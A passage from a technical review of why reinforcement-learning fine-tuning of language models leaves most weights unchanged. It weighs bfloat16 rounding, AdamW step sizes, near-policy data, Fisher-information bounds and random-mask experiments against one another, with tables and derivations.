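Much of this agreement is guaranteed, however. A weight outside the mask keeps its starting value in the masked run, and it is outside the mask because it ended the full run at (or very near) that value. If the full DPO and PRIME runs left the same share of weights unchanged as the published Tulu and Eurus-2 models did, 81.4% and 77.0% of the weights had to agree. On that assumption, about 68% of the weights inside the mask agreed after DPO and 59% after PRIME. Repeating the full run would show how much agreement to expect without a mask, which matters particularly for PRIME because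 the model samples its own training answers. The paper gives no such baseline for weight values.

The paper also reports that all the weights agreed within 0.0001, but this tolerance is strict only for weights larger than about 0.016. In DeepScaleR, 94% of the weights were still within 0.0001 of their starting values after RL.

The match in performance is also partly expected. Both runs start from the same model, so if the weights outside the mask never moved in the full run, freezing them would leave every update the same. Gradient clipping, which shrinks an update when the whole gradient is too large, could still cause small differences, because masking makes the gradient smaller. The experiment is therefore informative only to the extent that the frozen weights did move in the full run, either by amounts too small to register or by moving away and coming back.

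Nor does the original experiment show that these particular weights were needed, because it has no comparison with a random mask. Yu, Ma and colleagues added one when they repeated the experiment with on-policy distillation. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model and a model that handles images and text:

| Weights trained | Competition mathematics | Geometry problems with images |
|---|---|---|
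| All | 35.52 | 55.72 |
| Those that had changed in the full run | 35.10 | 54.24 |
| A random set of the same size | 32.92 | 52.30 |

These are each run's best scores. The changed weights did better than random ones in both cases, but by only about two points.

### Weights that moved and came back

Mukherjee and colleagues also followed individual weights through a PRIME run. They found that 72% never changed, 20% changed and ended at a new value, and 8% changed along the way but ended where they had begun because their updates cancelled out. The subnetwork read off at the end therefore leaves out more than a quarter of the weights that moved at some point. (The paper also says that about 8.5% of the weights ever updated lie outside the final subnetwork. That can't be right if the other figures are, since 8 out of 28 is 29%. The 8.5% is probably a share of the whole model.)

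The 72% figure may be a little too high, because a weight that changed and then changed back between two of the 21 saved versions would look untouched.

Training mostly changed the same weights repeatedly. About 7% of weights differed from one saved version to the next, and 28% had changed at least once after 20 intervals. If each interval had changed a new random 7%, that figure would have been about 77%. The paper's description of a consistently active subnetwork is therefore fair. But we can't infer that the task selected those weights, because changes to small weights show up more readily in bfloat16, and weights that are small at the start of RL are usually still small at the end.

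### Possible causes that made little difference

RL often includes a term that is meant to keep the model close to where it started. This KL penalty grows as the model's answers become less probable under the starting model:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability for the starting model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that most weights stayed unchanged even without the KL penalty, which would naturally tend to keep them in place. When they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Four published models trained with SimPO, a preference method with no KL term, had between 76% and 91% of their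 weights unchanged. Gradient clipping also made little difference to the share of unchanged weights.

A preceding round of SFT is not necessary either, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero had none.

The length of training has some effect on sparsity. Sparsity fell slowly to around 80% in the PRIME run, and Wu and colleagues also saw it fall gradually in models trained with PPO. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps as the PRIME model and still ended at 86%. They infer that the number of steps matters mainly early in training.

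That comparison is weak because the two models differ in much more than the number of steps. Within a model family, larger models tended to have sparser updates, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is far larger than the PRIME model. Two DPO runs from the same SFT version of Tulu 3 8B suggest that training settings matter more. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the published model, but 63.3% when Mukherjee and colleagues ran it themselves with batches of 32 examples. Smaller batches mean more updates per pass through the data, which may explain the difference.

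### Training on text the model already finds likely

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that most weights stay unchanged mainly because the training data is near-policy. If a model already gives an answer a high probability, they reason, learning from that answer requires little change. On-policy RL uses such data by design. DPO can use it too if the model was first trained with SFT on the same or similar answers.

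To separate the data from the training method, they looked at SFT on near-policy data and DPO on unfamiliar data:

| Model | Training | Near-policy data | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same, repeated with new answers (RAFT++) | Yes | 69.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO after SFT | Yes | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT on supplied answers | No | 6.8% |
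| Zephyr-7B-beta | DPO without SFT on the same data | No | 7.7% |

The first row uses rejection sampling, in which the model generates many answers, a filter discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. (For Zephyr, the paper's text gives 6.8%, but its table gives 7.7%.) SFT can therefore produce sparse updates and DPO can produce dense ones, so the choice between SFT and RL doesn't by itself determine how sparse the update is.

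RL changes few weights, but evidently not because it gives only a single score for a long answer. On-policy distillation also trains a model on its own answers, with feedback on every token, and Yu, Ma and colleagues found that it left 64% to 83% of the weights unchanged across the seven pairs of models they examined.

Several results fit the near-policy explanation less well. RAFT++ regularly replaces its training answers with new ones from the current model, so its data should be closer to the model than the data in ordinary rejection sampling, yet it changed over three times as many weights. Mistral-ORPO-beta was trained on fixed answer pairs without earlier SFT, which the paper elsewhere treats as unfamiliar data, yet 76.9% of its weights were unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO on the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, 85.4% of the weights were unchanged with mathematics solutions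 generated for the PRIME project, and 63.3% with Tulu's own preference data.

Part of the difficulty is that the paper classifies data by origin and doesn't measure how probable the data are under the model being trained. The solutions from the PRIME project may have been quite likely under Tulu even though another model generated them. The runs also differ in number of steps and other settings.

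Sparsity follows the size of the delta much more closely. Yu, Ma and colleagues measured the length of the whole delta vector as a percentage of the length of the starting weight vector. They list six models that began from the same distilled DeepSeek model:

| Training | Size of delta | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, with DeepScaleR as teacher | 0.828% | 26.6% |
| SFT, with JustRL as teacher | 0.719% | 29.0% |
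| RL (JustRL) | 0.497% | 34.7% |
| On-policy distillation from JustRL | 0.117% | 69.8% |
| RL (DeepScaleR) | 0.073% | 77.9% |
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.049% | 83.0% |

The models are in the same order in both columns. JustRL trained on its own answers, but it moved almost as far as the SFT models and changed almost as many weights. Near-policy data may therefore tend to produce sparse updates simply because training on them usually moves a model only a short distance.

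### Why near-policy data might move a model less

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, derive a limit on the gradient that applies to SFT, RL and on-policy distillation alike. For weight $i$,

$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\,\sqrt{F_i}, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

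Both averages are over the model's own answers. $F_i$ is the diagonal Fisher, which is the same for every training method given the same model and prompts. The methods differ in $a$, the learning signal.

In RL, $a$ is the reward for an answer minus the average reward for that prompt. If rewards are either zero or one, the first factor can't exceed 0.5. In SFT,

$$a = \frac{\nu(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} - 1$$

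where $\nu(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer in the training data. This ratio becomes enormous when the data contain answers that the model would hardly ever write.

In rejection sampling, the first factor is $\sqrt{1/P - 1}$, where $P$ is the fraction of the model's answers that pass the filter. The factor is 1 when half of them pass. The same formula covers a dataset with one fixed answer per prompt, with $P$ as the probability that the model writes exactly that answer. If that probability is one in a million, the factor is about 1,000, and long answers written by someone else are usually far less probable. The formula gives only an upper limit, so SFT gradients may be much smaller, but near-policy data rule out the extreme cases.

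Zhang and colleagues also explain why $F_i$ itself is small for many weights. A model gives each candidate for the next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising all the scores equally doesn't change the probabilities. At each token, a weight therefore contributes to $F_i$ only if it affects the scores of the likely candidates differently. In their example, "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" by the same amount barely affects the choice between them.

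But AdamW largely cancels out differences in gradient size, so a small gradient does not guarantee a small step. The limit on the gradient therefore explains small updates better under SGD than under AdamW, the optimizer used for most of the results here.

The direction of the gradients may matter more. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each new gradient and the running average of earlier ones. It was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. After 400 equal steps, a weight pushed the same way every time has moved 400 step lengths, but one pushed up or down at random has typically moved about 20, because most of its steps cancel. The paper uses this measurement to argue that RL gains little from averaging gradients over time, but the low similarity in RL would also help explain why RL deltas are small.

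Differences in learning rate also weaken the comparison between published SFT and RL models. Miahi and Belilovsky identify the learning rate as the main control on sparsity, and RL typically uses lower rates than SFT because higher ones make training unstable. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that they varied one factor at a time, that several factors may interact, and that the cost of controlled experiments sometimes forced them to rely on published models. Isolating the effect of near-policy data would require training the same model on familiar and unfamiliar answers with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of steps.

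## The view that small steps and rounding produce the sparsity

During RL, the optimizer can update a weight at every step and still leave it with its old value in the released model, because the steps are tiny and bfloat16 cannot represent most changes of that size. If a weight is unchanged, its updates may have been too small, or may have cancelled out too much, to show. The model still uses unchanged weights in its computation.

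### How a master copy hides small steps

In mixed-precision training, the model computes its outputs and gradients with a bfloat16 copy of each weight, rounded from an FP32 master copy. The optimizer adds its steps to the master copy, so steps too small to change the bfloat16 value accumulate there until their sum is large enough to change it.

AdamW usually moves a weight by about the learning rate, which is often around $10^{-6}$ in RL. If the starting model comes in bfloat16, each master weight begins exactly on a bfloat16 value and has to travel half a gap before it rounds to a different one:

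| Size of weight | Distance to travel | Steps needed, all in one direction | Average steps needed, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00024 | 244 | 60,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.000061 | 61 | 3,700 |
| 0.005 | 0.000015 | 15 | 230 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0000019 | 2 | 4 |

The last column assumes that each step is equally likely to go up or down, so the number of steps grows with the square of the distance.

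Without a master copy, none of these four weights would ever change, because rounding would erase each step before the next. In FP32, the gap between adjacent values near 0.02 is about 0.000000002, so a single step is easily large enough to change the weight.

Changes in the master copy don't affect the model's answers until they change the rounded value, so the hidden changes can't explain the test scores of a model that runs in bfloat16. But they do show that a weight's rounded value can stay the same even when training tends to change the weight.

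### Dense gradients and sparse stored changes

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of gradients were non-zero at each step, while about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same, so zero gradients cannot explain most of the unchanged values. They used RL to train five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, for 400 steps at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$.

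They also proved a limit on the size of an AdamW step, which depends on the decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ of its two running averages. The average gradient can't be much larger than the square root of the average squared gradient, because both summarize the same gradients. With weight decay switched off, as in these experiments, this gives

$$|\Delta w| \le \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}}$$

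once training has run for a while. The limit is $10\eta$ with PyTorch's default settings and $1.41\eta$ with the settings that many language-model developers use. Even a sequence of gradients designed to produce a large step, 100,000 tiny gradients followed by large ones, reached only $6.57\eta$ with the default settings. With steady gradients the step is $\eta$.

A step of $\eta$ is likely to change the rounded value only if the weight is smaller than about $256\eta$, or 0.00077 at this learning rate. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in the five models are larger than that. The measured sparsity is slightly higher than these percentages, probably because gradients often change sign and partly cancel.

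*SparseRL-Sync* compares several formats at the same points in one RL run. Nearly all the FP32 master weights changed between model updates, but after conversion only 2.43% had changed in FP16, 0.61% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. The training step was the same in each case, so the differences between formats come entirely from rounding. Four other RL setups gave nearly the same figures for FP32 and bfloat16.

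These comparisons cover single steps, and a whole run could still leave some weights unchanged. *RL's Razor* (Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, 2025) examined the whole run. According to Zhu and colleagues, it found that most of the sparsity vanished when the weights were stored in FP32, but the extra weight changes this revealed did not improve task performance. RL therefore doesn't need the sparsity in order to work.

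### Longer runs and higher learning rates

If unchanged weights are merely waiting to cross a rounding boundary, more training should reduce their number. Zhu and colleagues measured between 36.3% and 91.7% of weights unchanged in twelve published and newly trained RL models, using their stricter relative test. The three SFT models they measured had between 0.6% and 18.8% unchanged. Five of the RL models began from the same distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights:

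| RL model | Training data | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Mathematics | 53.8% |
| Archer-Code | Programming | 52.5% |
| DeepCoder | Programming | 45.5% |
| ProRL | Mixed | 38.4% |
| ProRL, second version | Mixed | 36.3% |

The ProRL models, trained for more than 3,000 steps, have the lowest sparsity. Accumulating small steps would produce this pattern, although the models also differ in data and settings. Some of the percentages may be too low to compare with those for bfloat16 releases because the test counts smaller changes when a file is in FP32, which probably affects DeepScaleR's percentage too.

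A more direct test is to make the steps larger. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. They conclude that zero gradients can't be the cause, which follows, since a larger learning rate would have no effect on a weight whose gradient was always zero. But they don't report the learning rate or the resulting sparsity, so their test doesn't show how sensitive the sparsity is to the learning rate. A higher rate also produces a different model, and some of the weights that changed might have had nothing pushing them to change in the original run.

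Comparing two networks trained in the same run also gives some evidence. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the language model will get. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues set the critic's learning rate to $10^{-5}$, ten times the language model's. With AdamW and Qwen3-8B, about 61% of the critic's weights changed, compared with about 12% of the language model's. The two networks learn different things, so the learning rate may not be the only cause.

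Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable at learning rates above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so in practice developers can't raise the rate very far. RL updates may therefore look sparse partly because RL works only at learning rates too low to change most bfloat16 values quickly.

### A limit on how far each step changes the model

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding hides small changes, but argue that something else must keep the changes small and determine where they occur. The first part of their explanation is that one RL step can alter the probabilities of the model's answers by only a limited amount.

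RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has an ideal target for each step, which is the current model with good answers made more likely:

$$\tilde{q}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $R$ is the reward. If training fits the model to this target in one small step, from weights $\theta$ to $\theta^+$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta^+} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le (1 + o(1))\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde{q} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

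where $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes as the target gets closer to the current model. The model therefore moves no further than the distance to the target, and the target is built from the model's own answers.

If rewards are one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, and $\beta$ is very small, the target keeps only the correct answers. Its distance from the model is $\log(1/P)$, where $P$ is the share of the model's answers that were already correct. This is 0.69 if half were correct and 2.3 if a tenth were. For SFT on a supplied answer that the model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing, the distance would be 13.8. These distances are too large for the approximation to be accurate, but they illustrate why RL has a nearer target.

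Some RL methods, including the one Zhu and colleagues used in their runs, have no KL penalty, but they clip the ratio between each token's new and old probabilities. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If every ratio stays within $\varepsilon$ of one, the KL distance per step is of order $\varepsilon^2$ for small steps. This could explain why removing the penalty made little difference to sparsity in the experiments from 2025. Clipping does not guarantee that every ratio stays within the range, because a change to a shared weight can still raise the probability of a token that is already outside it.

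To get from probabilities to weights, Zhu and colleagues use the Fisher matrix $F$, whose diagonal is the diagonal Fisher. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\!\top} F \Delta$$

If the left side is at most $K$, and $F$ has a sensitivity of at least $\mu$ in every direction the update can take, then

$$\|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

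up to an error that vanishes for small $K$.

The argument's weak point is $\mu$. If the model's answers barely depend on a weight, moving that weight adds almost no KL distance, so the limit allows it to move a long way. A weight with a Fisher value 10,000 times smaller can move 100 times as far for the same KL distance. The argument therefore limits how much a step changes the model's behaviour, but it does not show that most individual weights stay still. It also applies to only one step at a time, and in a run without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues saw the distance from the starting model rise steadily.

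### Whether rounding causes the sparsity or amplifies it

Zhu and colleagues say that precision amplifies an existing bias. Their training software keeps the optimizer's records and adds up gradients in FP32, so small steps are not lost. They reason that if a weight still has its old value after hundreds of steps, training must have consistently pushed it only weakly.

The argument is right about weights that are consistently pushed in one direction. The runs on the 1.5-billion-weight model lasted 320 steps with four updates each, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. A weight that AdamW pushed the same way in all 1,280 updates would move about 0.0013, which is 21 times the movement a weight near 0.02 needs to round to a different value. If such a weight ends at its old value, something other than rounding must have limited its movement.

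But random update directions would be enough to produce the sparsity, without any preference for particular parts of the network. After 1,280 steps, each equally likely to go up or down, a weight has typically moved about 0.000036. A weight near 0.02 must move 0.000061 before its rounded value changes, so most weights of that size would keep their old values. Gradients from small batches of sampled answers are noisy, so a random walk is a reasonable first guess at how they move most weights.

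The sparsity alone therefore doesn't show that RL tends to change certain weights. That claim has to rest entirely on Zhu and colleagues' separate evidence that changes fall in similar places in different runs.

### Predicting sparsity from the size of the delta

Near-policy training usually produces small deltas, so it is hard to tell whether near-policy data or small step size explains the sparsity. The most useful exception is JustRL, which trained on its own answers but moved nearly as far as the SFT models and changed nearly as many weights.

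A rough calculation can test whether rounding accounts for the pattern. On average, a bfloat16 weight keeps its value if its delta is less than about 0.28% of its size. Suppose that weights and deltas both follow bell curves and are independent. If $r$ is the length of the delta vector divided by that of the weight vector, the expected share of unchanged weights is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{0.0028}{r}\right)$$

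The formula contains nothing about rewards, data or training method. Here are its predictions beside the measurements that Yu, Ma and colleagues made with exact bfloat16 equality:

| Training | Size of delta | Unchanged, measured | Unchanged, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, image-and-text model | 0.039% | 84.7% | 91% |
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 0.049% | 82.4% | 89% |
| RL (DeepScaleR) | 0.073% | 77.4% | 84% |
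| On-policy distillation from JustRL | 0.117% | 69.3% | 75% |
| Self-distillation, Qwen3-4B | 0.173% | 62.2% | 65% |
| RL (JustRL) | 0.497% | 34.4% | 33% |
| SFT, JustRL as teacher | 0.719% | 28.9% | 24% |
| SFT, DeepScaleR as teacher | 0.828% | 26.6% | 21% |
| Offline distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 11.9% | 3.1% | 2% |

The formula's predictions are off by at most 12 points across the study's 13 pairs of models. In the models with small deltas, fewer weights stayed the same than the formula predicts. At least at this level of accuracy, there is no surplus of unchanged weights for a special property of RL to explain.

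The calculation is crude because it treats every matrix alike and uses delta sizes from models already rounded to bfloat16. It also doesn't explain why RL deltas are small, and the data could be part of the reason.

The comparison between on-policy distillation and SFT doesn't settle that question either. Yu, Ma and colleagues used the same starting model, teachers and prompts for both, but they ran SFT for three passes through the data at a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and distillation for one pass at $10^{-6}$. Based on the batch sizes, SFT made roughly 3,200 updates and distillation about 530, if nearly all of the 17,000 or so prompts had a usable answer. Allowing for the falling learning rate in SFT, a weight pushed steadily in one direction could have moved about 30 times as far as in distillation. The SFT deltas were 17 times as large with one teacher and 6 times as large with the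 other, so the settings could account for the whole difference.

Two other experiments vary the data or the training method at a fixed learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky generated new answers only every 32 steps, so the model trained on answers from an older version of itself. Sparsity per step stayed above 98.5%, only slightly lower than with fresh answers. Small departures from on-policy data evidently have little effect on sparsity, though answers 32 steps old are still much closer to what the model would write than text from another source.

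The gradient directions measured in *Do We Need Adam?* instead suggest that SFT should change many more weights than RL even at an equal learning rate. Successive gradients pointed in similar directions in SFT but not in RL, although both runs used the same 1.7-billion-weight model, learning rate and batch size. By the table of steps above, a weight near 0.02 would then change after about 61 steps in SFT and 3,700 in RL. However, Mukherjee and colleagues took the measurement at a single training step, and a few weights with very large gradients can dominate the similarity. Most weights in SFT may therefore move much less consistently than the overall similarity suggests.

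### How the optimizer changes the count

Changing the optimizer also changes the step sizes, even with the same data. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, SGD visibly changed only about 0.01% of Qwen3-8B's weights, far fewer than AdamW. With PPO on the same model, 99.92% of weights were unchanged under SGD and 87.9% under AdamW. In a 500-step run on logic and programming puzzles that became harder as the model improved, 99.8% of the 1.7-billion-weight model's weights were unchanged under SGD and 86.7% under AdamW.

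Mukherjee and colleagues, who first reported RL sparsity, attribute the difference to AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient. This enlarges steps that would otherwise be too small to change the weight after rounding. They also accept that gradients would be very unlikely to be sparse with unlimited precision. Their account is therefore close to the rounding explanation.

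The learning rates allow a rough check. SGD ran at a rate of 0.1 and AdamW at $10^{-6}$, but because AdamW also divides by the recent size of each weight's gradients, it multiplied most gradients by between 1 and 10. SGD's steps for most weights were therefore a hundredth to a tenth as long as AdamW's, or between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$. Over the roughly 270 steps of a mathematics run, even a constant push would move such a weight by at most 0.000027, so a weight near 0.02 would round back to its old value.

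The 0.01% of weights counted as changed in the SGD model, about 800,000, may not account for everything it learned. The paper counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 0.00001. With steps this short, most changes that survive rounding should be in very small weights, where bfloat16 can register movements well below that threshold. An exact comparison could find many times as many changed weights, which makes 0.01%, the most extreme sparsity figure in this literature, one of the least certain.

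The same experiments offer an easy way to test whether this sparsity matters for learning. SGD reached a similar reward at learning rates of 0.1 and 1, did worse at 0.01 and failed at 10. For a given gradient, a step at a rate of 1 is ten times as long as at 0.1, so it may change many more weights. If it does, SGD can learn equally well without the extreme sparsity seen at 0.1.

### Deriving the Fisher bound on gradients

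None of this explains why the gradients themselves are small for most weights, which is what the Fisher bound addresses. To derive it, Zhang and colleagues start from the sensitivity of an answer's log-probability to weight $i$:

$$h_i(x,y) = \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Averaged over the model's own answers, this is zero. The probabilities of all answers add up to one, so raising some of them has to lower others:

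$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[h_i] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

In RL, the expected gradient is the average of reward times sensitivity. Because the sensitivity averages to zero for each prompt, subtracting the prompt's average reward $\bar r(x)$ makes no difference:

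$$g_i = \mathbb{E}[r\,h_i] = \mathbb{E}[(r - \bar r(x))\,h_i]$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares. Since the mean square of $h_i$ is the diagonal Fisher $F_i$,

$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(r - \bar r(x))^2]}\;\sqrt{F_i}$$

SFT instead averages $h_i$ over the supplied answers. This equals an average over the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by $\nu/\pi_\theta$, its probability in the training data divided by its probability under the model. Subtracting one from each weight doesn't change the average, so the same inequality applies with $\nu/\pi_\theta - 1$ in place of the reward difference.

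A small Fisher value therefore guarantees a small expected gradient, but a large Fisher value doesn't guarantee a large one. To test whether weights with large Fisher values also tend to have large gradients, Zhang and colleagues ranked the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by Fisher value and by gradient size before RL training. They estimated the Fisher values from 800 answers and the gradients from 2,400 answers to other prompts. The top 1% of weights by Fisher value contained 47.4% of the top 1% by gradient, compared with 1% for a random selection. The Fisher ranking was also fairly stable, with 73% of the original top 1% still in the top 1% after 1,000 steps of RL.

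Some of the 47.4% may come from sampling noise. The random error in each weight's estimated gradient also grows with $\sqrt{F_i}$, so even if the true gradients were all zero, the largest estimates would tend to belong to high-Fisher weights. The result is therefore better evidence about the noisy gradients that training uses than about the expected gradients in the theorem.

Zhang and colleagues proposed that Fisher values are low because a weight affects the scores of likely next tokens similarly. To test this, they compared the Fisher value at each token position under the model's own probabilities with the value it would have if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. The value under the model's probabilities was 16% of the equal-probability value before training and 4% after 1,000 steps.

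However, the model's confidence alone could produce a low ratio. The Fisher value depends on how differently a weight affects two tokens drawn at random from the model's predictions. If the model gives one token a 90% probability, both draws will be that token 81% of the time, and the difference will then be zero. Comparing only pairs of different tokens would show whether a weight affects likely tokens similarly.

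The bound suggests a test that compares SGD with AdamW. The weights that change under SGD should have high Fisher values relative to their size. This link should be much weaker under AdamW, which largely evens out differences in gradient size.

### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations describe different stages of the same process. Near-policy data can limit the gradients and make their directions less consistent. The learning rate, the optimizer and the number of updates then determine how far each weight moves, and the number format determines whether that change shows up in the stored value. The evidence is strong for the effect of the number format, good for the effect of step size, and much weaker for near-policy data as a separate cause.

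The claim that RL doesn't push most weights is incompatible with the explanation based on small steps and rounding. The dense gradients and FP32 measurements also rule that claim out, but they are still consistent with a weaker one, that RL pushes most weights without moving them far in any direction.

To separate the effect of the data from that of the step size, one could train copies of one model on its own correct answers and on correct answers from another source. All runs would use the SFT loss, AdamW and the same number of updates, and each kind of data would get one run at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and one at $10^{-5}$. Saving the FP32 master weights would show the deltas before rounding. If only the learning rate matters, the two kinds of data should give deltas of the same size at each rate. If near-policy data has its own effect, the model's own answers should give smaller deltas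 at both rates.

The same files could be used to test whether the weight changes hidden by rounding contribute to the new skill. The test would revert every weight in the FP32 model whose bfloat16 value changed, keep only the deltas too small to change that value, and run the result in FP32. If this model does no better than the starting model, the visible changes are necessary for the new skill. If it recovers much of the gain, the weights that looked unchanged also encode the task.

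## Whether there is one subnetwork or many

Experiments can test whether a set of weights is enough for a skill, whether the fine-tuned model depends on that set, and whether other sets could have worked equally well. These are separate questions, and few experiments test more than one.

In the four-weight example, the third weight is both sufficient and necessary in the fine-tuned model. But training only the first weight, with the other three frozen, could move it from 0.50 to 0.81 and give the same output of 1.01. The same is true of the second and fourth weights. Four non-overlapping subnetworks of one weight each can therefore be trained to do the task, although the fine-tuned model relies only on the third weight.

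### Twenty random masks

The best evidence for many subnetworks comes from training. Adewuyi and colleagues drew 20 random masks that each selected 1% of the weights, and used each mask to train a fresh copy of the same model with RL. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, and two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B on school word problems and on sorting names alphabetically. Nearly all the masks matched or beat full training.

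The masks were drawn at random, so they overlap only as much as chance predicts. Any two share about 1% of their weights, and all 20 together cover about 18% of the model. Their success despite being random needs explaining.

Adewuyi and colleagues' multiple ticket hypothesis is that a pre-trained model contains a huge number of small sets of weights that RL can train successfully, so a large enough random draw will usually include one. If we count all 20 masks as successes, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of masks drawn this way would work. Spreading the trainable weights across the network seems to help, since training only the first layer or only the last gave worse results than a random mask.

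They then tried smaller masks, with five random draws at each density. Results stayed close to those of full training down to 0.05% of the weights, fell sharply at 0.01%, and collapsed below that. Training also broke down more often with masks than without, which made results at low density vary widely between masks.

The runs lasted only 100 steps for mathematics and 150 for sorting names, so the comparison may partly reflect how fast each setup learns. No model had more than 1.5 billion weights. Adewuyi and colleagues expect that harder tasks may need more trainable weights.

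### Fewer weights, larger steps

The masked runs also used much higher learning rates than full training, which turns out to matter a great deal. If only 1% of the weights can move, and they are typical of the rest, each has to move about 100 times as far to have the same total effect. With AdamW, whose steps are roughly the size of the learning rate, a simple rule would be to divide the usual rate by the density. This is close to what Adewuyi and colleagues arrived at by trying different rates:

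| Density | Rate used, 0.5B models | Rate used, 1.5B model | Rate by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.05% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 0.001% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The last column is a calculation from the density alone. It is the same correction as DARE's rescaling.

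At a density of 0.01%, where performance drops, the rates are well below the rule's value. The rule gives steps of 0.01, while a typical weight in a model of this size is about 0.025, so a few such steps would overwrite the weight's pre-trained value. The drop may therefore come from a limit on how far individual weights can move before the model breaks, rather than from having too few of them.

*Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports the same need for large learning rates in SFT. As the masks got sparser, the solutions were further from the pre-trained model, even though fewer weights were being trained. The loss also curved less along the trainable weights, which is why training stayed stable at learning rates that would destabilize an ordinary run.

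The simple rule implies that a 1% mask produces a delta vector about ten times as long as full training does. Moving the weights that much farther may do harm that the test scores don't measure. Adewuyi and colleagues suspect that random masks make the model forget more of its earlier skills, because the masks include weights that RL would normally leave unchanged, but they did not test this.

### Why a random mask might be enough

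Their explanation is that an RL step only needs to change the model in a small number of ways. The KL distance that a small change $\Delta$ to the weights produces can be split into separate directions:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j^{\top}\Delta)^2$$

Each $v_j$ is an eigenvector of the Fisher matrix $F$, a direction in the space of all weights. Its eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ measures how much the model's answers change when the weights move in that direction.

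The argument assumes that a small number $r$ of directions account for almost all of the response. It also assumes that each direction $v_j$ is spread over many weights, so that no entry exceeds $\mu/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $\mu$ is a modest constant. Finally, it assumes that each step is small, which the clipping in RL is supposed to ensure.

Under these assumptions, only the $r$ numbers $v_j^{\top}\Delta$ matter. If a mask leaves $k$ weights free and $k$ is comfortably larger than $r$, training can usually reproduce all $r$ numbers by adjusting those weights. A different mask would reproduce them with different weights. Similarly, two equations in a thousand unknowns can usually be solved by adjusting any two of the unknowns, as long as every unknown appears in both equations.

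Adewuyi and colleagues estimated $r$ by saving the gradient at each of 150 training steps on the name-sorting task, and found that the gradients had an effective rank of about 44. This is weak support because the rank of 150 gradients can't exceed 150, however many directions matter, and because the gradients were averaged over whole batches, while the Fisher matrix in the theorem is defined from individual answers.

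They say that the small rank explains why performance collapses near 0.01% density. But in the 0.5-billion-weight model, 0.01% is 49,000 weights, over a thousand times the estimated rank of 44. The theorem has unknown constants that might account for the difference, so there is no contradiction, but nobody could have predicted the threshold from the rank.

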